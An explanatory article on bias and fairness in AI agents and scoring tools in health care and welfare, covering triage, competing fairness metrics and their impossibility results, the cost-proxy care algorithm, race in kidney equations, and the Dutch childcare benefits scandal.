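# Bias and Fairness in AI Agents Used in Health Care and Social Services

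## What does bias mean when an AI agent acts in health care or welfare?

Hospitals, insurers and welfare agencies decide who gets help, how soon and how much. Software has long played a part in these decisions, mostly by calculating a score from a fixed set of facts about a person for a nurse or caseworker to use. AI agents do more than calculate scores. They run on large language models (programs that have learned to produce text from large amounts of writing) and can read a file, look up missing information, choose an outcome and enter it in a records system. Some agents work for the institution, and others work for the person who needs help.

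Bias in this setting means that people with equal needs get unequal outcomes, and that the difference is linked to a group they belong to, defined by ethnicity, sex, age, language or disability, for example. This definition is difficult to apply because need is hard to observe, and because there are several ways to compare outcomes, so the same system can be fair by one measure and biased by another.

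### What counts as an agent

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required four properties, drawing on *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and similar work. The system must have enough autonomy to do most of a task alone and turn to its user only for critical choices. It must handle complex goals, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a database query or a form submission) without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change something outside the conversation. It must also handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks.

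That last requirement is strict for hospitals, where most products do one kind of job, and the Index left out agents that serve a single field. Other definitions are broader. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) includes any language-model system with "some degree of autonomy and tool access", and the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers agents "capable of autonomous actions". A definition between these works best for health care and welfare: an AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a records system.

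### Two cases, step by step

Triage means deciding which patients to treat first and how urgently. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, describe it as a systematic assessment of urgency and risk, and point out that in general practice it ranks patients without diagnosing them. Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. A nurse assigns level 1 to patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention, and level 2 to those with a high-risk situation, new confusion or severe distress. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests or scans, the visit will take. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Worrying vital signs can move a patient from level 3 to level 2. Under-triage means giving a patient a lower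 urgency than their condition warrants.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department where an agent does the first assessment. She says, in her second language, that something heavy has been sitting on her chest since the morning. The agent first takes in the case by turning her words into a standard complaint. Alamoudi and colleagues note that language software can match "feeling pressure in chest" to angina, but warn that a system calibrated mainly on majority-language patients may rank people lower if they describe symptoms differently. Next, the agent gathers information by opening her record and reading her blood pressure, and it may ask a follow-up question. It then decides between level 2 and level 3. It acts by placing her in the queue and, at level 2, alerting a nurse. Finally, it records the level with a line of explanation, which the physician who sees her later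 will read first.

A food-aid application goes through the same steps more slowly. A father of two applies, and the welfare agency's agent reads his form and pay slips. His working hours vary from week to week, so the slips do not match the figure in the state's wage database. The agent can average the slips, ask him for a letter from his employer, or pass the file to a caseworker, and the eligibility rules may not specify which. It then marks the application as approved, refused or incomplete, sends a notice (perhaps with a deadline for the letter), and writes "income unverified" in the file. Some US states already have software that reviews food-aid cases, though most of it is older and simpler than this agent.

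In both cases the formal decision is the third step, but it depends a good deal on the second. One more question might have moved the woman to level 2. A salaried applicant can meet a request for a letter in five minutes, but the same request may cause a day labourer with four employers to lose the whole claim.

Neither agent can observe need directly, so each relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else. Blood pressure and wording stand in for a failing heart, and pay slips for a household's poverty. Other systems have used the cost of past care as a proxy for illness. A proxy can also reveal what a designer meant to hide, as a name may reveal ethnicity even after someone has deleted the ethnicity field.

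### Biased sentences and biased actions

Most tests of bias in language models grade text, for example by checking whether a model prefers a stereotyped ending to a sentence. Biased text causes harm through its readers. If a chatbot writes that some group of patients exaggerates pain, those patients wait longer only if a nurse believes it. Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly.

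Bias is also harder to detect in an action than in text. A reviewer who reads a single notice asking an applicant for one more document will see nothing wrong with it. If the request is biased, that will show only when the case is compared with those of similar applicants who were not asked. Cut-offs complicate matters further, because they can hide or magnify a small difference in how a model rates two patients. The difference has no effect if both are assigned to triage level 3, but if one is assigned to level 2, the other may wait an hour longer.

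What a model says about fairness is weak evidence of how fairly it acts. In *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests in hiring, lending and medical triage, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) use "masking" to describe a possible gap between the two, in which a model gives even-handed answers about groups but still makes different decisions about their members. They predicted that masking would appear and that disparities would grow as the set-up became more agent-like. Across four models, neither happened in the way they had predicted. This result does not show that real agents are free of these problems, because every condition was a single call to a model, with no tools run. For now, the possibility of masking is a good reason to measure agents' actions, but the study is not evidence that agents act less fairly than they talk.

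When a person must approve an AI agent's output before it takes effect, the output is closer to a recommendation than an action, at least formally. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the person reviews the output. Alamoudi and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's recommendation, among the risks of computer-assisted triage.

### Whose agent, and which are in use

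An institution's agent pursues the goals of a hospital, insurer or welfare agency, while an applicant's agent pursues those of the patient or claimant. A hospital's chat assistant is still an institution's agent, even if it spends all day talking to patients. The worry about an institution's agent is that it treats two applicants differently, while the worry about applicants' agents is that some people have a good one and others have a poor one or none.

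Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, gives the clearest view of the AI tools institutions use in late 2026. It sells three assistants, Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients, and Penny for billing and operations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), more than 300 health systems use Epic's patient record summaries, and 11 use its note-writing tool for bedside nursing. Emmie answers patients' health questions from within their own records, a feature that first went live at Sutter Health in March 2026. Early adopters are building their own agents on Agent Factory, a platform Epic plans to release widely in 2027. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that since October these agents have also been able to fetch information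 and carry out tasks in other companies' applications.

Much of this is drafting. Art prepares a note and a clinician reviews it, so many of these products would not count as agents under the Index's strict criteria. Administrative uses are moving faster. Epic (2026) reports that at Summit Health, a medical group, Penny cut the time for submitting medication prior authorizations (requests for an insurer's approval before treatment) by 42%, and that staff accept 92% of the generated responses without edits. The acceptance rate could equally reflect excellent drafts or hurried checking. Epic also says that Penny will eventually complete billing codes and appeals independently, within limits that each organisation sets. *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Amazon's agents for managing appointments and prescription refills became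 generally available in November. Booking an appointment is an action in the full sense because it takes up a free slot.

Adoption has been slower for clinical decisions. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that Epic was still only exploring such agents in October. ICT&health's *Healthcare needs AI agents but fears losing control* (2026) describes broad support for agents in routine operations but much less for autonomy in diagnosis or treatment. Computer-assisted triage is already in use, mostly with older machine-learning methods, but research on it concentrates on emergency departments and hospitals. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies, of which 19 used real patient data from those settings. The other three concerned primary care and relied on invented cases or interviews. Few studies in this literature report results separately by age, ethnicity,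 language or income. The adoption figures above come from the vendors and count organisations, so they do not show how many patients an agent affected, or which ones.

Applicants' agents are at an earlier stage. Nabile Safdar, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, expects patients to send their own agents to book appointments, and says health systems will have to block these agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). Schmitz and colleagues found that people dealing with government used language models mainly to write the text of claims and complaints, and still worked through the websites by hand.

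### Four tests of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. Four of them are enough to describe most of the evidence on health care and welfare. Suppose a tool either flags a person or does not, and each person either is in need or is not. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that is in need.

**Equal selection rates.** The tool flags the same share of each group:

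P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

This test, also known as statistical or demographic parity, ignores need. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Triage is more like predicting reoffending. If heart attacks are more common among the old, a department would be wrong to give level 2 to equal shares of old and young patients. The test's one practical merit is that an auditor can run it without knowing who was in need.

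**Equal error rates.** Among people in need, the tool finds the same share in each group. Among people not in need, it wrongly flags the same share. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) names this condition "equalized odds":

P(flagged | in need, A) = P(flagged | in need, B)

P(flagged | not in need, A) = P(flagged | not in need, B)

The second line compares false positive rates, the share of people without the condition or fault whom the tool still flags. Which line matters more depends on what happens to people who are flagged. In triage they get faster care, so the harm falls on those the tool misses, whereas in a fraud check they are investigated, so the harm falls on those it flags wrongly.

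Calibration means that a score has the same meaning in each group, so that among people with the same score, the same share is in need. For a yes-or-no flag, the matching condition is predictive parity, which means that the share of flagged people who are truly in need (the positive predictive value, or PPV) is equal across groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that without calibration, people have an incentive to treat equal scores differently by group. For example, a doctor might do this if they know that a score of 0.3 means a 20% chance of illness in one group and 40% in another. Calibration and predictive parity are similar but not identical, as Chouldechova notes. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because scores above the cut-off may be distributed differently in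 each group.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The full definition is demanding, because a woman who had been a man might also have had a different job, medical history and doctor. Most experiments use a simpler version, changing only one demographic detail in the file, often the name, and comparing the decisions. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes. Morla and colleagues, who test models this way, distinguish the name swap from Kusner's definition. A name also hints at social class and varies in familiarity, so a changed decision can't be attributed to ethnicity alone.

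The swap can be done without knowing who was truly in need, which is a large practical advantage. Tests of error rates and of what scores mean require that knowledge, and the records usually hold only a proxy, such as whom doctors admitted or whom investigators charged. If doctors overlooked illness more often in one group, a tool that copies their decisions can pass both tests while repeating the oversight.

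### Why the tests conflict

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 40% of group A and 20% of group B are in need. In each group, a tool finds 70% of the people in need, and 80% of the people it flags are in need. The tool looks even-handed on these two measures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 400 | 200 |
| In need and flagged (70%) | 280 | 140 |
| All flagged (80% of them in need) | 350 | 175 |
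| Flagged but not in need | 70 | 35 |
| All people not in need | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| Selection rate | 35% | 17.5% |

A person who is not in need is more than two and a half times as likely to get a false flag in group A as in group B. No rule in the tool has to mention the groups for this to happen. The gap follows from the base rates, through a formula that Chouldechova gives:

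false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If p is the share of a group in need, the tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, which is a quarter when PPV is 80%. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group flagged wrongly, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share not in need, gives the false positive rate. This is 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.7 = 0.117 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.7 = 0.044 for group B. If both groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different p, their false positive rates cannot match.

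Correcting one disparity in the table creates another. If the tool still finds 70% of those in need but group B's false positive rate rises to 11.7%, it will wrongly flag 93 people in that group instead of 35, and only 60% of its flags there will be correct. Equal selection would require flagging 350 people in group B. Only 200 people in that group are in need, so at least 150 of the flags would be false, however accurate the tool.

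Whether the results in the original table are unfair depends on what the flag is used for. If it leads to urgent care, the tool misses 30% of the people in need in each group, which many people would accept. If it leads to a fraud investigation instead, and "in need" in the table now means "has committed fraud", 70 innocent people in group A would be questioned, compared with 35 in group B.

The formula came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. The developer answered, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ that much, a score that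 satisfies predictive parity must differ between the groups in its false positive rate, its false negative rate or both.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result, for scores and not only for flags. They ask for calibration within each group, for the same average score among people in need in both groups, and for the same average score among people not in need. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reasoning is short. Call the average score of people in need m₁ and that of everyone else m₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ in each group. Subtract group B's equation from group A's:

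p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so everyone in need must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. An agency therefore cannot avoid the conflict by replacing AI agents with caseworkers.

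The swap test can also conflict with the group comparisons. Suppose the tool in the table uses only symptoms and vital signs. Changing a patient's group label then doesn't change the tool's answer, so the flip rate is zero, but the false positive rates are still 11.7% and 4.4%. Its operators could equalize those rates by setting a stricter cut-off for group A. Two patients with otherwise identical files might then get different answers because of their group, and the tool would fail the swap test.

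### How much the conflict matters in practice

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of the three group tests: equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning. It also proves that no finite checklist of such tests can certify a system as fair, because if the two groups' data differ in any way, some further test will fail. In this theorem, every statistical difference between groups counts as a potential unfairness, including differences that no patient or claimant would mind. The result is a good argument against treating "passed all checks" as a certificate of fairness, but checking is still useful, because the paper also shows that the worst remaining disparity shrinks as well-chosen tests are added.

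The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few auditors demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV to each differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. They found many combinations that satisfy all three conditions as long as the base rates are less than 20 points apart. In the worked example the base rates are 20 points apart, right at that limit, and a solution still exists. A tool that found 68% of those in need in group A and 72% in group B, with 82% and 77% of its flags correct, would have false positive rates of 10.0% and 5.4%, so no gap would exceed 5 points. Better prediction also helps. Raising PPV from 80% to 90% in the original table lowers the false positive rates to 5.2% and 1.9%.

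Some advisers to clinicians already suggest a tolerance close to this size. Alamoudi and colleagues give the example of a triage system whose model is reviewed whenever the share of urgent cases it catches differs by more than 5% between groups.

All three conditions are harder to meet together when groups differ more in need, as they often do in medicine. Bell and colleagues tested a dataset from a diabetes hospital in Bangladesh, where 90% of the women in the sample and 45% of the men had the disease. Although 62% of the sample were ill, a selection that met all three conditions existed only if the tool flagged between 5% and 10% of the patients. Dividing people into smaller groups, such as by both sex and ethnicity, generally widens the differences in base rates and leaves fewer solutions. The method also establishes only that a fair selection exists, given full knowledge of who turned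 out to be ill. A triage agent has to find that selection before anyone knows who is ill, using information such as a blood pressure reading and a patient's one-sentence description of heaviness in the chest.

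## How did a health algorithm come to underrate Black patients' needs?

Software that selects patients for extra care has to learn from data that hospitals already record. The developer picks a training target, the quantity that the model learns to predict, and hopes that it tracks patients' needs closely enough. In the best-documented case where it did not, the target was patients' future medical costs. The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, yet it gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier white patients.

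### What the software did

Many US health systems run care programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one commercial product from a class of tools that, by industry estimates, scores about 200 million people in the US each year. They did not name the maker, but *Fairness* (2020), a set of MIT lecture slides that cites The Washington Post, identifies it as Optum.

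The software used a year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. Its developer left race out of the inputs. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment. A score above the 55th percentile sent the case to the patient's primary care doctor, who saw extra information from the records and decided whether the programme would help.

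Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and inputs, and the later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

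The usual checks would have missed this. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so a comparison of selection rates would have suggested that the software favoured them. The score was also close to calibrated for its own target. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Writing E for an average, the results were:

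E(cost | score, Black) ≈ E(cost | score, white)

E(illness | score, Black) > E(illness | score, white)

The hospital's Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in medical spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in care. They cite a randomized trial in Oakland in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

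### Two equally sick patients

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for individuals. Two 60-year-old women both have diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease. The first sees her specialists regularly. The second works shifts without paid leave, misses most of her specialist appointments, and goes to the emergency department when her breathing gets bad.

| | First patient | Second patient |
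|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Primary care | $1,200 | $900 |
| Specialists | $4,300 | $1,000 |
| Medicines | $6,500 | $4,700 |
| Emergency care | $0 | $3,000 |
| Total cost this year | $12,000 | $9,600 |
| Predicted cost next year | $12,000 | $9,600 |
| Enrolled if the cut-off is $12,000 | Yes | No |

Even if both cost predictions are exactly right, only one of the two equally sick women gets a nurse. The first woman's care costs $3,000 per condition and the second's costs $2,400, so the second would need five conditions to reach the cut-off, 25% more than the first woman's four. The real gap was similar: at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%.

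If the software predicted the number of active conditions instead, both women would score 4.

### Changing the target

To measure the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure measures the gap but does not reliably predict what better software would do, because the simulation used data on illness that no tool could have had in advance and never gave a freed place to a sick white patient below the cut-off.

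In a second experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that were closer to what a developer could build. They used the same kind of data for each, excluding race, and varied only the outcome the model was trained to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Training target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
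|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which these programmes are best placed to reduce. Predicting cost was still defensible on its face, because the programmes exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

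The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a model trained on diagnoses can still underrate the needs of people with poor access to care.

The original data came from a single hospital, but the software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then suggested a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

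The doctors' review, by contrast, corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the study. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors had extra information and the authority to choose differently. Hospitals usually offer this kind of review as the safeguard when an AI agent makes the first selection.

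### Why leaving race out did not help

The developer had already removed race from the inputs, but the bias remained because the algorithm was trained to predict spending. Any model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce differences in spending, whichever inputs it uses. Adding race would have changed little, since the score already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

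A counterfactual swap, which changes only a patient's recorded race, would not have revealed the bias either, because the software did not use race. An AI agent that sorts patients by such a score will reproduce its bias, even if the agent treats patients the same regardless of their names.

### Race inside the kidney equation

Bias can also enter through a formula that uses race openly. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it (the estimate is called eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average, and the designers of the older equations raised the result for Black patients to allow for this. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the standard equation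 of 2009 was:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The last factor raised the estimate by 16%, though *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) gives a range of 16% to 21%. Laboratories typically printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

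The 2009 equation gives a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 an eGFR of 18.6 if he is white and 21.5 if he is Black. In the United States, a transplant candidate starts to build up waiting time when eGFR falls to 20 or dialysis begins, so the white man qualifies and the Black man, with the same blood test result, does not. A Black patient reached 20 only when the figure without the race factor fell to 17.3. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* describes delays first in referral to a kidney specialist and then in joining the transplant list.

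The race factor was meant to make estimates of kidney function more accurate. David Jones, a historian of medicine at Harvard, told The Markup (*Is the patient Black?*, 2025) that people saw such tools as a progressive step for Black patients but did not check carefully enough how they worked in practice. The factor also raised Black patients' estimates too much. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues compared estimates with direct measurements in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). The old equation's estimates were too high by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others, as HealthDay reported in *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* (2021).

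Inker and colleagues did more than delete the factor. They fitted the whole equation again without race, so that for the same man it became:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

This gives 19.7 whatever his race, which qualifies him. The result lies between the two old ones, so Black patients now appear sicker than before and others appear healthier. In 2021, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended that all laboratories adopt the new equation immediately.

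A study of 9,522 Black adults, summarized in the NHS's *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function*, estimated that deleting the factor without refitting the equation might raise the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%, and might move 29.1% of those who already had the disease to a more severe stage. The refitted equation also raises the estimate for Black adults, but it lowers the national total with the disease from 29.6 million people to 26.9 million, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. These changes affect treatment as well as transplants, because doctors reduce the doses of some drugs when the kidneys are weak. Medical Xpress (2022) reported a Harvard projection that 1.47 million non-Black adults might no longer need such adjustments.

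The new equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes a disagreement over how serious this is. Inker and colleagues found modest bias, while another group found that dropping race made creatinine-based estimates clearly worse. Both groups favoured a second blood marker, cystatin C, whose relation to kidney function does not vary with race. Equations that combine it with creatinine were more accurate and left smaller differences between Black patients and others. As with the care programme, the better remedy was to measure something closer to the patient's condition. The cystatin C test costs more and many laboratories do not offer it, so the task force also called for its wider use.

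Transplant authorities then tried to compensate patients whom the old equation had delayed. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* sets out a policy, in force since 5 January 2023, that backdates the waiting time of affected Black candidates. Boston Medical Center reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidates. Transplant rates for other patients did not fall, though Rohan Khazanchi, one of the study's authors, told Oza that this may be because more kidneys became available in the same years. Khazanchi also warned that the policy favours people who had regular care and therefore had old laboratory results to show. Patients who became very ill before seeing a specialist gain little from it.

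### How far practice has changed

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) described a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools, but the change is far from complete. The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity, along with guidance on 15 medicines and a smaller number of devices and laboratory tests. It also reports that many physicians and hospital systems are fighting to keep race adjustments. Some of their concern is about accuracy. The kidney results show that this is a real question, though the answer may differ from tool to tool.

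Algorithms with a badly chosen training target are much harder to count than formulas with a race term. Anyone can find a race term by reading the formula, but finding the fault in the care programme's software required access to its scores, its target and the patients' later health records. Obermeyer has told TIME that he and his colleagues worked with some of the companies and "undid a lot of that bias". In an April 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, he said that many of the algorithms then used for this purpose still had the bias. The evidence that it has been corrected therefore comes mainly from the companies that cooperated.

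Many new tools still serve financial purposes. In KFF's June podcast episode *AI* (2026), Toyin Ajayi, who runs the care provider Cityblock Health, estimated that about 60% of investment in health care AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment (the correction of payments for how sick patients are). A tool built to predict payments may do so accurately, but problems arise when a hospital uses its output to decide who needs care. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) writes that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect unequal results, while federal requirements are narrowing. He also notes that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

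## What went wrong when welfare agencies scored claimants by computer?

The hospital software ranked patients to offer them extra help. Welfare agencies have mostly used scores to find claimants whose applications may be wrong, so a high score leads to questions, delays and sometimes a debt. Their data are also weaker than a hospital's, because records of "incorrect" claims show only what investigators looked for and judged to be an error.

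Public agencies also score people for other purposes, such as screening child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some of the best-known cases involving benefits come from the Netherlands, the UK and Arkansas. These all used simpler software than an AI agent, but several US states are now bringing AI into the same kind of work.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), low-income families can receive up to 96% of the cost and high-income families a third. The tax service pays the money in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a mistake on a form can leave a family with a large debt.

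Between April 2013 and November 2019, the Dutch tax service used a "risk classification model" to decide which new applications and changes its staff should check by hand. The Ministry of Finance's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how it worked. Once a month, just before payment, the model gave every pending decision a risk score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring cases as they had time for, without knowing the score or the reason for it.

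The tax service had built the model from past applications that its staff had judged correct or incorrect. The better an indicator separated the two groups, the more weight it got. Parents whose own contribution was small scored higher, for example, because staff had found more errors in their applications. Other indicators included income, benefit debts, single parenthood and the distance between home and daycare. Over the years, the service added new examples, many of them cases that the model itself had selected. It also added some randomly chosen cases, without which the model could not have learned about errors among the people it never flagged.

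One indicator was "Dutch citizenship yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. The ministry says it was included because there had been a fraud case involving Bulgarians at the time, and because staff had noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. Trouble with the forms is a reason to help those applicants, but the model sent them to an enforcement team. The indicator lost predictive value as more correct applications from non-citizens entered the training data, and the service removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

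The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* later measured the results using data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. For each measure, the table shows the rate at which it affected people of foreign origin divided by the rate for people of Dutch origin.

| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
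| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection because of a high benefit amount | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Fraud investigations centred on childcare providers | 16.10 | ended |
| Checks before the final award | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The second row suggests that the citizenship indicator was only part of the problem. That check selected people for receiving a large benefit, yet in 2014 it picked out people of foreign origin 5.6 times as often. Low-income parents receive the largest benefits, so the amount was a proxy for poverty and, to some extent, for origin. The citizenship indicator was also "yes" for anyone with a Dutch passport, including people with a second nationality, whereas the Institute grouped people by origin. Removing the indicator earlier would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. The ministry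 found that non-citizens were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores, but so were city residents, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000.

These ratios compare selection rates and do not measure how many people in each group had made a mistake. The ministry says demographics explain part of the pattern but does not rule out bias. The Institute considered the differences large and persistent enough to create a legal presumption of indirect discrimination. The Institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, explained in NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) that parents who complain therefore need no further proof, and the tax service has to show that it did not discriminate in their case.

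Most of the damage was done after selection. The ministry says a new applicant could wait several months for the first payment, while existing recipients kept their old benefit but did not get the increase they had asked for. Staff sometimes lost documents and then cut the benefit because the documents were missing. Many parents who asked which document was missing got no answer. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the service to reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was more than €3,000, the service added the "intent or gross negligence" label by default, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Poorer parents tended to owe more because they had received more.

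The service also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its detection methods. This gave it a financial reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was correct.

Some of the clearest discrimination took place outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Childcare providers were among the first to notice the pattern because they dealt with many families at once. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that half the parents at a daycare centre in Almere had lost the benefit, almost all of them from foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had noticed that a tax official was recording which parents had dual nationality. The providers went to the Dutch data protection authority, and the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the investigation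 public. In July 2020, the authority concluded that the tax office had used data on nationality unlawfully and that, as its chairman told the Associated Press (2020), the whole system was discriminatory. It later fined the tax office €2.7 million, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By that summer, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the state had promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused of fraud. The argument over such models continues. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) describes a May report in which a state commission called for an end to the government's data-driven profiling in its current form. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, the commission repeated the demand in its final report.

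### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department began work on a model called Smart Check in 2019, the year the national scandal broke. The department wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. The city gave journalists its code and documents and ran tests for them on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the full story, written by Lighthouse with MIT Technology Review and *Trouw*.

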